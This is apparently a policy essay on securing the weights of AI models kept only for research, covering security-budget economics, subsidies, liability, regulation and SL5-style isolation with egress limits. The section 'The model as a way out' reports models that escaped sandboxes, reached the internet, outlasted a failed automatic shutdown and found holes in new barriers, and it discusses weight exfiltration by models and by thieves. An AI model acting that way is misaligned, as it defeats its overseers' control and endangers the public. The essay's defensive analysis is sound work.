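Differential security would also let a company try stricter protection on a few models before extending it to the rest. The essay warns against designing the strongest possible system without considering the people who have to work in it, and suggests asking staff what they need. For interpretability teams, that would mean finding out which experiments require the weights and which would work through a restricted tool.

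### When stealing a variant adds little

Many research variants arguably don't justify strong security. Small interpretable networks and flawed copies of open-weight models offer a thief almost nothing. A helpful-only version of a commercial model offers much more, but a thief could instead steal the commercial model and train away its refusals, so guarding the helpful-only version more strongly would only shift the theft to the commercial model.

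Suppose a helpful-only version is worth 100 to a thief, and the product's weights are worth 98 because removing the refusals costs 2. If the company makes the helpful-only version impossible to steal, the thief takes the product instead and is 2 worse off. If the company does the same for a held-back model worth 130, the thief again takes the product but is 32 worse off. The extra protection is therefore worth much more for the held-back model.

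The same reasoning is a good argument for guarding a variant at least as well as the product. A small team might copy a helpful-only model to its own machines for an experiment, and a thief who broke into them would get nearly everything the product's defences protect.

The proposal survives the objection because it covers only internal models that pose more risk than the best public one, but the objection suggests that the list should be short. It should include withheld frontier models, as well as versions with extra training in hacking or biology, because a thief would otherwise need the data and expertise to repeat that training. Most model organisms can be left off, since few thieves would want a model that would deceive them too.

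The hard cases are variants whose abilities nobody has measured. A company that assumed they were no more capable than the models they came from would probably be right about most of them, but a few may have become more dangerous than any model on sale. Testing every variant in depth would be expensive. A quick automated check could catch those few, and it costs little compared with SL4 security.

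## Who pays to guard a model that earns nothing

SL4 protection is expensive, and a company deciding whether to buy it will consider how much it would itself lose in a theft. Stealing a study-only model wouldn't reduce the company's sales, as stealing a commercial one would, so the company may have sound business reasons to guard it less, even if a thief could do just as much damage with it.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

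*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) describes a well-known method for setting a security budget. A firm has one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. It estimates the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack would succeed without added protection, and the money it would then lose, and multiplies the three to get the expected loss. In this model, the firm cannot make an attack less likely, but it can spend money to make one less likely to succeed, and each further dollar helps less than the one before.

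The firm should keep spending until another dollar of protection would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. For two broad families of formulas linking spending to risk, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without added security. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later restatement of the model, mathematicians have since extended the result to many other formulas. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presents the 37% limit to executives as a practical benchmark.

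In one of the two families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With one set of numbers, the firm should spend only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of a business unit, which so many people may know about that monitoring them all would cost too much. A model might be a similar case if dozens of researchers have copied its weights to their own machines.

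### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and in millions of dollars. Suppose someone is certain to try to steal a model's weights, and succeeds with probability 0.2/(az + 1). Here z is what the owner spends on added security, and a measures how much protection each dollar buys. If the owner spends nothing, the thief succeeds one time in five. If a theft would cost the owner L, the owner's total expected cost is

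0.2L/(az + 1) + z

One more dollar of spending reduces the first term by 0.2aL/(az + 1)² dollars. Setting this equal to one dollar gives az + 1 = √(0.2aL), so the best budget is

z = (√(0.2aL) − 1)/a

Suppose a is 0.1 and a theft of the commercial model would cost its owner L = 5,000, mostly in lost sales. Then 0.2aL is 100 and its square root is 10, so the owner should spend 90, which leaves a 2% risk of theft.

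A theft of the study-only model would cost its owner 200, including such things as the investigation, legal fees and the design secrets a rival could learn from the file. This figure excludes the cost of training, because the owner still has the weights after a thief copies them. The owner should spend 10 on security, which leaves a 10% risk of theft.

| Whose loss counts | Loss from a theft | Best spending | Remaining risk |
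|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the commercial model | 5,000 | 90 | 2% |
| Owner of the study-only model | 200 | 10 | 10% |
| Everyone, including the owner | 20,000 | 190 | 1% |

Without added security, the owner of the study-only model would expect to lose 40. It spends a quarter of that on security, the largest share this formula ever justifies, so it is not being careless. The commercial owner spends only 9% of its expected loss. If a theft would cost the study-only model's owner less than 50, it should spend nothing on added security, because even the first dollar would save less than a dollar.

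But if a thief uses the weights to attack hospitals or power stations, the victims can lose far more than the owner does. Economists call this an externality. Suppose the total loss to everyone is 20,000. The right budget is then 190, which reduces the risk to 1%. Raising the study-only budget from 10 to 190 would cost 180 and reduce everyone's expected loss by 1,800, but only 18 of that saving would go to the owner.

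By the same standard, the commercial owner also spends too little if its model is equally dangerous. Raising its budget from 90 to 190 would cost 100 and save 200, so society misses a net gain of 100, compared with 1,620 for the study-only model. Revenue helps protect a model because it gives the owner more to lose, but the size of the owner's loss need not depend on how dangerous the model is.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or for national and public assets. They assume a firm that treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. Most people would pay extra to avoid such a gamble, so 190 is probably too low a budget for society.

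They also assume that a firm can buy security a little at a time, without fixed costs. This poorly describes the higher security levels, which may require new hardware or a separate network. In the example, the owner of the study-only model gains only 10 by spending the right amount instead of nothing. If it also had to pay a set-up cost of more than 10, it would spend nothing, and the risk would stay at 20%. The commercial owner gains 810 from its security spending, so it would still pay the same set-up cost.

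### Reasons the gap may be smaller

Most study-only models probably belong to companies that also sell models, and the same guards, login systems and monitoring can protect both. Gordon and Loeb leave out the case where one investment protects several sets of information, but the example can be extended to cover it. If a single break-in would expose both models, the company stands to lose 5,200 and should spend 92, which leaves a risk just under 2%. The study-only model accounts for only 2 of that spending, because protecting the product already justifies the rest. This works only while the study-only model's weights stay behind the product's defences. If a research team copies them to a separate cluster, the company has to decide again how much to spend on protecting that copy.

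The owner also has a reputation to protect. A company that had called a model too dangerous to release would be badly embarrassed if someone stole it, and might lose customers for its other products or face new regulation. But a theft damages the company's reputation only if people hear about it, so fear of embarrassment is a stronger reason to prevent a public leak than to prevent quiet copying by a spy. It may even encourage a company to keep a theft secret.

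A study-only model may become a product later. If the chance of that is one in five, the owner's expected loss from a theft rises from 200 to 1,160, and the owner should spend 38, which leaves a 4% risk of theft. This gives the company no extra reason to guard a model it would never sell, such as a model organism built to deceive.

Finally, a model without customers may be cheaper to protect, because its owner can cut it off from most networks. If isolation makes each dollar ten times as effective, so that a is 1, the owner should spend 5.3, which leaves a 3.2% risk. That is about half the spending and a third of the risk without isolation. The risk is also not much higher than the commercial model's 2%.

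Even with isolation, the owner's interest differs from everyone else's. With a at 1, the best budget for society is 62, which gives a 0.3% risk, and the owner still spends less than a tenth of that. The owner may not even choose isolation, because it reduces the owner's total expected cost by only about 18. An isolated network that cost 50 to set up would therefore lose the owner money, even though it would be an excellent investment for society.

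The argument that security for a study-only model will be underfunded is strongest when the holder has no products, or when a company keeps the weights outside its main defences. It is weaker when the model is stored on the same well-guarded servers as a valuable product.

### What is known about real budgets

Developers do not generally publish what they spend on guarding each model, so outsiders have very little data to check whether they spend less on study-only models. The claim that they do is based much more on economic theory than on evidence.

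Some evidence suggests that companies spend too little on security in general. Gordon and Loeb cite a 2001 survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach within the past year. Among the organisations that estimated their losses, the average loss was more than $2 million. They inferred that many firms were not investing enough. But breaches alone are weak evidence of this, because even the best budget in their model leaves some risk of a breach.

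*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how government and industry could improve security at AI companies, reports that former employees of frontier developers have described a lax approach to safety and security. The employees attributed this to a wish not to slow progress. These developers sell products, so if the employees are right, revenue does not guarantee good security.

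The LLaMA leak and the reported break-in at NovelAI do not settle the question either, because LLaMA earned nothing and NovelAI depended on its models for income.

#### Safe Superintelligence

A company without revenue can still be well funded. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2025) reported that investors had put $1 billion into SSI in its first year. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), SSI raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, when it had no revenue or product. SSI had raised a total of $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

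The $190 million budget in the worked example would be less than 3% of that money. SSI may also have as much reason to protect its weights as a company with customers, because investors value the company for research that nobody else has. Suppose a theft would wipe out a tenth of its $32 billion valuation. With a at 0.1, SSI should spend $70 million on security, which would leave a 2.5% risk of theft. That is close to the result for the commercial model.

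It is unknown whether SSI spends anything like this. Calcalist reported that the company had no sign at its Tel Aviv office, that employees did not list it on LinkedIn and that many of them worked from home. Hiding the staff makes it harder for a spy to find someone to bribe, but it costs almost nothing and does not show how well the company guards its weights.

SSI has said more about its plans for computing power. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI, and that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

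SSI is also an imperfect example of a company with a study-only model. 机器之心 reported in late August 2026 that one investor had expected SSI to release its first model that month. SSI's backers are funding something they hope will eventually earn money, and they would have less reason to pay to secure a model that never will.

#### Universities and non-profits

A university that borrows a model for research is closer to the study-only owner in the example, since it has no investors or share price to protect. There seem to be no public figures on what universities spend to guard such weights. The nearest evidence comes from other sectors. Mitch and colleagues found that smaller health-care providers had trouble completing legally required security assessments because they lacked in-house experts. Many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, said security rules made it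 hard to work for the US government. Although a university is much larger than such a start-up, the research group that holds the weights may not be.

Some non-profits are extremely rich. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owned 26% of OpenAI's commercial arm, a stake worth about $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and had committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the companies and people who have profited from frontier AI could pay for research into better security tools. Non-profits might then get the tools on favourable terms. This would help a university with the cost of software, but the university would still have to hire people to run it.

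### Public money

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why the market will not pay for enough security. First, companies suffer only a fraction of the harm. For example, a foreign state could plant a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war without affecting the company's peacetime profits. Second, companies face the collective action problem that Anthropic also cites.

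Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, wants the US government to fund security research and eventually build highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the buildings, and companies would help run them. Sharing them would solve the problem of set-up costs, because several model owners could use a facility that none of them would pay for alone.

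The government could also subsidise an owner's security spending. In the worked example the owner bears only 1% of the total loss, so if the government paid 99 cents of every dollar spent on security, the owner would choose the right budget of 190 and pay 1.9 of it. A plain cash grant would work less well, because the owner could spend it on computing power instead.

With a 99% subsidy, an owner has little reason to look for a cheaper way to guard its model, and taxpayers may wonder why they are paying to protect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The case for a subsidy is better when a university has a model worth studying and no money to guard it. The government can also help by sending its own experts to test a holder's defences. Mitch and colleagues note that the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA already do this free of charge for defence contractors.

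### Liability

Liability would make the owner pay for the damage a thief does with the weights. In the example, this raises the owner's loss from 200 to 20,000, and the owner then chooses to spend 190 without any subsidy. The government does not have to know which security measures work best, because the owner has a strong reason to find out. Companies that profit from frontier AI would pay for the risks they create, which seems fairer than making taxpayers pay.

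This works only if the owner can pay. Nobody can collect $20 billion from a research institute with assets of $500 million. If the institute expects to lose at most $500 million, it should spend about $22 million on security, which leaves a 6% risk. That is better than the original 10%, but much worse than the 1% that society needs. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer would want to inspect the defences before covering such a loss. But insurers would have trouble setting a price because so few thefts are known.

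Victims also have to trace the damage to the stolen weights, which would often be difficult. Suppose courts could do so for only one theft in ten. If the owner could pay in full in those cases, its expected loss from a theft would be 2,180, and it should spend 56 on security, leaving a 3% risk of theft. Liability might also discourage an owner from investigating or reporting a suspected theft, because a report could lead to a ruinous lawsuit.

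Liability therefore works better for a rich company whose weights might leak publicly than for a poor institute whose weights a spy might steal.

### Enforced standards

Enforced standards require the holder to take security measures before anything goes wrong. Mitch and colleagues compared seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. In each case, regulators had decided that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection, or the government wanted to protect its own data.

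The chemical rules were probably the closest to what a study-only model needs. They applied to sites that held more than a certain quantity of dangerous chemicals, because an attack on a site could harm people outside it. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such sites. The rules set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each site proposed its own way to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research, where controlling who enters may make more sense than fencing the campus. A similar rule for weights could apply to anyone who held a sufficiently dangerous model, whether or not they sold it.

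Those rules also show how such a system can fail. A review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. In 2023 the law behind the rules expired, and CISA lost the power to enforce them.

Nuclear regulators have a stronger position because they can suspend or revoke the licence that every plant needs to operate. They also inspect the plants. Health regulators inspect far less, since their rules cover more than a million organisations and at one point they had only 60 investigators. In the early years they mostly let organisations assess themselves. When they began to audit a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department had a similar experience with contractors who certified their own cybersecurity. Inspectors could visit every frontier AI developer because there are so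 few, but that would be harder if the rules also covered every university with a copy of a model.

Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of rules produces the best security because too little data on results is public. They outline several possible systems for AI, including one that would apply only to developers whose models the US government uses and another that would offer a voluntary industry certificate. Neither of these two gives the holder of a study-only model much reason to take part, since the model has no customers who would ask for the certificate.

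The strictest proposal would cover a model that is never sold, because it sorts developers by how much computation they used in training. Developers in the highest tier, which begins at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, would have to defend against foreign states, undergo regular audits and let government teams try to break in. A law with a revenue threshold, such as California's SB 53, can fail to cover a dangerous model whose owner earns little.

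The proposed fines depend on revenue. They would start at $10 million for the worst violations and could grow by $5 million a day, but a cap would limit the total to a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2%, to protect smaller developers. At 2%, a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $200 million, while a holder with no revenue would owe nothing. A cap based on assets or training costs would avoid this.

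The regulator in this proposal could also suspend a developer's training or deployment. That might worry a research group more than a fine, but it would not protect stored weights, which a thief can copy even when nobody is using them. If the holder cannot afford to protect its weights, the regulator would need the power to order the holder to move them somewhere safer, and public money to pay for the move.

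## The Security Level 5 proposal and isolating a model that has no customers

Nobody has announced a site that reaches SL5, RAND's security level for stopping the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been working on a standard for such sites since 2025, and Sella Nevo has proposed a US government programme to build them. The Task Force is thinking mainly of companies whose AI systems will soon do most of their research. But a frontier model kept only for study could probably move into an SL5 site more easily than any other frontier model, because nobody outside needs its answers.

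### What an SL5 site requires

The first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, methods years ahead of anything public, and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. It covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company can't add these quickly once it has a dangerous model.

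The weights would stay in a "weight enclave", a small network containing only the machines that work on them directly. A larger company network for other research would surround it. This larger network would be air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility. A company could have several enclaves but could not link them directly, and anything too big for an enclave's narrow outgoing channel would have to travel on encrypted disks.

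The draft sets no limit on the number of copies, but these rules make each extra copy burdensome to keep. This is useful because less secure copies are among the attack routes that Nevo takes from RAND. A study-only model is likely to have such copies, since developers usually save a large model's weights many times during training. Moving the finished model into an enclave achieves little if the last few saved versions stay on the training cluster.

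The chips inside the enclave must keep the weights encrypted except while computing with them. They must also stop the host computer from reading their memory, so that an intruder who controls that computer cannot get the weights. Current chips don't fully do this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and commercial chip makers do not plan for an attacker who physically tampers with the chip.

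The building rules are based on those for the secure rooms that US intelligence agencies use. Staff enter through interlocking doors, the walls block radio signals, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights.

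A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues say in the draft that they do not know whether private vetting is enough against a state. They are also unsure how much staff monitoring is feasible in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### What Nevo asks of the government

Nevo wants the United States to be able to adopt SL5, whether or not it does so immediately. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. The National Security Agency and CISA would help companies audit their software, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to replace insecure code and prove mathematically that a program is safe. Other agencies would fund more secure chips, trace where AI hardware comes from and design background checks for staff.

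Every three months, government hackers and spies would attack the most important AI systems in earnest, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and, in some tests, an employee's login. Commercial testers cannot imitate a state's methods this closely. Intelligence agencies would also share classified information about threats to AI systems with companies.

After a feasibility study, the government would pay for small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could also house models in an emergency, if they turn out after training to need strong protection. A frontier model that its developer withholds fits this description well.

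Nevo gives no price for a pilot, and the tens of billions are a rough figure without a breakdown. A site for one study-only model should cost far less than a full-scale one, since one terabyte of weights fits in the memory of a single rack of chips and only a few people use the model. How much less depends partly on whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which Thiergart and colleagues leave open.

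### Progress by late 2026

In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart said the Task Force had about 40 people and hoped to make SL5 possible within three years. By March 2026 its technical group had grown to 100, including security engineers from frontier companies. The target was now 2028 or 2029, and a company that had prepared should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to it.

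The US government has begun work on standards. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the American standards agency, held a workshop with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a security framework for AI data centres. That month it also published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations that fall far short of SL5. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), connects this work to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres.

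The most optimistic document is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026). It presents a design for an SL5 site that only runs trained models, and concludes that one could be built today with proven technology. Nevo had written that the country was years from being able to defend these systems against states, and Thiergart and colleagues are still waiting for better chips. RAND's design avoids some of the difficulty by limiting what the site does. The software is fixed, connections are limited, few people may enter, and data diodes let data flow in only one direction. RAND accepts that these limits make the design unsuitable for most purposes and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilots.

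The experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still ranked two pieces of hardware among the ten most important areas for progress: chips that protect weights while computing with them, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that could profit from the recommendations. Even so, the experts would probably not have given this hardware such priority if adequate versions were already on sale. By late 2026 SL5 had a draft standard and at least one design, but no publicly announced site.

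### Half a day or a thousand days

Isolation helps most against a thief who has to send the weights out over a network. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot send data any faster. The cap works only if the weights are much bigger than everything the enclave legitimately has to send out.

A limit on outgoing data may do little to slow the theft of a popular commercial model's weights, because the limit has to leave room for customer traffic. Suppose a company's customers receive two terabytes of text a day from a model whose weights fill one terabyte. The company can't set the limit below two terabytes a day without turning customers away, and at that rate the weights could be copied out in half a day. A study-only model has no customers. If its researchers need to take out at most one gigabyte of results a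 day, the limit can be set at that amount, and copying out weights of the same size would take 1,000 days.

A thief could shorten the 1,000 days by compressing the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found sixteenfold compression feasible on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The same ratio here would cut the time to about 63 days.

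These times assume that the thief can use the whole channel. People would probably notice that, because customers and researchers would get nothing through it. If only 1% of the traffic could carry stolen data without attracting attention, every theft would take a hundred times as long.

| Illustrative case | One-terabyte file | Same file compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, whole channel | 12 hours | 45 minutes |
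| Commercial model, 1% of the channel | 50 days | 3 days |
| Study-only model, whole channel | 1,000 days | 63 days |
| Study-only model, 1% of the channel | 274 years | 17 years |

Stealing the study-only model this way takes 2,000 times longer in every row because its channel is 2,000 times narrower. But 63 days is still short compared with the eight months in the earlier example between the first use of a withheld model and the appearance of an equally capable open-weight one. To make the theft of a compressed file take at least eight months, the company would have to limit the channel to about 260 megabytes a day (62.5 gigabytes divided by 240 days). That limit would still allow about 40 million words a day, far more than a research team could read.

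A narrow channel is also easier to monitor. *Data center security standards for AI*, an analysis by the American think tank FAI, warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems. Software can inspect every byte of 260 megabytes a day, and people can check samples. FAI adds that the value of lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to shut a system down. That decision should be easier for a study-only model, because only the researchers would lose anything.

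### What the limit does not stop

An egress limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. The vetting and the rule that two people must be present are meant to prevent this, but they fail if both people are working for the thief.

The limit also gives small files little protection. One gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of the model's answers, so in 63 days a thief could take out about 16 billion tokens and train an imitation on them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs among the things an SL5 site has to protect. A study-only model is easier to protect from this if its researchers can work within a limit of a few megabytes a day, but many experiments would need more.

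The ideas behind a model contain less information than its weights, so an engineer can memorise a better training method and leave the building with it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers controls that extend to remote work, travel and communication, and leaves each organisation to decide which of its insights justify such controls. If a model was built to test a new design, the design may be worth more to a rival than the weights.

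### Why interpretability makes isolation harder

People who only want a model's answers can exchange text with it from outside the enclave. Interpretability researchers, however, need white-box access, which produces an enormous amount of data.

An illustrative model with 100 layers, each passing on 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, produces 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes, of internal activity for every token it reads. A test on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, therefore produces about 330 gigabytes, a third of the size of the weights file. Sending that out at one gigabyte a day would take almost a year. If a company raised the limit enough for researchers to take such recordings home, it would also become feasible to send out the weights.

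The analysis therefore has to happen inside the protected system, with only the conclusions leaving it. If, for example, software inside the enclave picked out the 50 strongest features for each token and stored each one in eight bytes, the 330 gigabytes would shrink to 40 megabytes, which fits easily within the daily limit.

Some of the tools would have to stay inside too. A common tool for finding features learns two lists of numbers for each feature, one to detect it and one to reconstruct its effect. With a million features, the lists for one layer of the illustrative model would take about 65 gigabytes. To publish such a tool, a research group would have to send out a file as big as the compressed weights.

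The larger problem is that the researchers' own programs have to run beside the weights. A program that can read a model's internals to study them might also be able to copy them. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore ban interactive coding inside the enclave and require all code to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there. They also warn that operations that are each harmless when checked separately could together leak data. They do not yet know whether their proposed defences against this are practical for interpretability work.

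Interpretability researchers tend to work in small steps, looking at one result before deciding what to try next. Thirty steps of ten minutes each take five hours. If someone has to review the code before every step and each review takes a working day, the same thirty steps take six weeks.

Researchers could recover some of that time by writing and testing their programs on an open-weight model outside the enclave, then submitting only the finished version. The company could also approve a general toolkit once and let researchers change its settings freely, for example which layer to record or which feature to turn up. This would suit routine measurements, but new methods need code that nobody has approved yet. RAND's design for a site with fixed software has the same weakness, so it would work well for a held-back model that people only question but poorly for one whose internals they are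 trying to study.

### The model as a way out

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, which might try to copy its own weights out or sabotage research. Many defences against state attackers would also work against a model. The proposal's first draft leaves measures designed specifically for this threat to later versions.

How serious the threat is depends on what researchers let the model do. They can study a pure predictor, as in microscope AI, without giving it tools, so it has little opportunity to act. To study how an agent behaves, they have to let it run programs and pursue goals, if only in a simulated world, so it is very important that the agent can't get out of the simulation.

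In the July 2026 incident described earlier, OpenAI's models broke into four other services as well as Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet again. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Nobody has reported that a model copied its own weights out in either incident.

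The September delay shows why an egress limit is more useful than an alarm. A model with an unrestricted connection carrying 1.25 gigabytes a second, a normal speed for a data centre, could have sent out a one-terabyte file in under 14 minutes, before the alarm went off. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, it could have sent about 115 megabytes by the time it stopped, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the file. This example does not describe the connection in the actual incident.

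In October OpenAI stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, attributes the change to a series of incidents. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). 日本時事新聞 reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that a separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Those 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem and give the order.

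OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they still found ways out of some isolated machines and new routes to the internet. This suggests that software barriers built by careful engineers can have holes that only a very capable attacker finds. An air gap is stronger because there is no outside connection to find. OpenAI has cut its models off from the live internet, but the SL5 draft would require disconnecting the whole network, including the researchers' own computers.

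Even physical isolation needs regular checks. In July, Irregular was testing OpenAI's models on simulated break-ins and had told them they had no internet access. OpenAI reports that someone had configured the environment wrongly, so the models could reach the public internet. In one test, the made-up target's name was also the name of a real website. A study-only model that goes to several outside testers will run in several such environments, and each could be misconfigured in a similar way.

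Monitoring what a model does inside the barriers has improved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which an internal model had taken actions it should not have, a new monitoring system caught considerably more of them. OpenAI judged the cases the system missed to be minor. In one, the model had looked around other machines without a good reason. A harmless case like this would deserve more attention in an enclave, where another machine may hold the weights.

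### What isolation costs the researchers

In August, OpenAI wrote that its new measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused many kinds of work after the July incident and restarted them one at a time as each met the new requirements. A significant number were still on hold in mid-August, as was its largest planned run of trial-and-error training.

The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A study-only model running on 20 chips would therefore need about four more, which is affordable. The first stage of monitoring inspects the model's internal activity at every token, so interpretability tools can help guard a model as well as study it.

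OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced the harm to the kind of research that study-only models support. The delay to such research depends partly on which work a company moves first, and a company with products to ship may not always put safety research first.

Full SL5 would be harder on researchers than anything OpenAI has described. They could not work from home or from an ordinary office, bring a phone to their desk, or look up a paper on the live internet. Many good researchers can choose where to work, and some would go elsewhere. Without them, the team may take longer to find out whether the model is dangerous, and would then have to guard the weights for longer.

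The SL5 draft lets each company decide which models need its protection. For most study-only models this burden is too great, because a thief would gain little from stealing them. The delay is easier to justify for a frontier model far ahead of everything on sale. A company can also adopt only the less demanding parts of SL5. Without needing a windowless building, it could make remote theft much slower by keeping the weights in one place, setting a hard egress limit and removing old copies from other machines.

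### Outsiders and secrecy

Isolation also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to check its claims. An academic visiting an SL5 site would need a top-tier employee as an escort at all times. If 20 outside researchers each came for one 40-hour week, employees would spend 800 hours escorting them. Thiergart and colleagues have also not settled how to vet people who are not US citizens, which could affect even the British government's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced testers of frontier models. Nevo's government-owned sites would also limit entry to vetted people whose work requires it.

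Outsiders could instead send in their programs and receive the results. They would have to trust that the company had run the right program on the right model. The chips that SL5 calls for can prove cryptographically which software they are running. If the proof also covered a digital fingerprint of the weights, an outside researcher could check both the program and the model without seeing the weights. No one seems to have tried this on a frontier model under study.

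Whoever checks the enclave's outgoing data for stolen weights also sees every finding before the public does. If that person works for the developer, the company could cite a security rule to hold back an embarrassing result, and outsiders could not tell whether the security concern was real. An independent inspector would help, provided the inspector could block a file only for its size or for hidden data and had to record the reason each time.

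## California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice on unreleased weights

California and the European Union both have rules that mention unreleased weights, but neither requires developers to isolate a model as strictly as an SL5 site would. *California SB 53* (2025) makes the largest developers publish how they secure such weights. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists protections that companies can adopt to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A laboratory with no revenue that trained a powerful model purely to study it would probably escape nearly all of these duties.

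### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it is released. The model must also be general, meaning that it was trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A predictor trained on much of the internet, as in microscope AI, would qualify, but a program trained only on chess would not, however much computation was used. The total includes any further training a developer does on an earlier model, so a helpful-only version of a frontier model is also a frontier model.

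The duties apply to whoever trained the model or began to train it. A university that only borrows the weights has no such duties, even if its copy is the easiest to steal.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A laboratory with no revenue is therefore large if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold, but an investor with a small stake would not normally make it large. Safe Superintelligence reportedly had no revenue in 2025, so it would not have been large in 2026 unless its affiliates' revenue exceeded the threshold.

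SB 53 does not define gross revenue. Non-profits usually record donations as revenue, so one that received $600 million in gifts might count as a large developer the following year, while a start-up that raised the same amount by selling shares would not.

### What a large developer must publish

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The clause sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with only SL2 security could comply by describing it accurately.

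However, a large developer must also follow its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises that two people will approve every request for access to the weights, the state can enforce that promise. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The penalty is also small compared with the $190 million cost of proper protection in the earlier worked example.

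A developer can remove details from the published framework to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. This is a sensible compromise, since a complete account of the defences would help a thief.

California also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes risks from storing a model, so it can apply to weights that nobody is running.

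SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may not cover every serious misuse of a stolen model. It covers a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, whoever is using it. But it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, so it might not cover an attack by hackers who closely directed a stolen model.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. A study-only model is never deployed, and sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore have several outside teams test such a model without telling the public that it exists.

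### When a theft counts as an incident

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the clause on weights, unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If Linwei Ding had copied a frontier model's weights instead of Google's design documents while a law like this was in force, this clause would not have required Google to report the theft.

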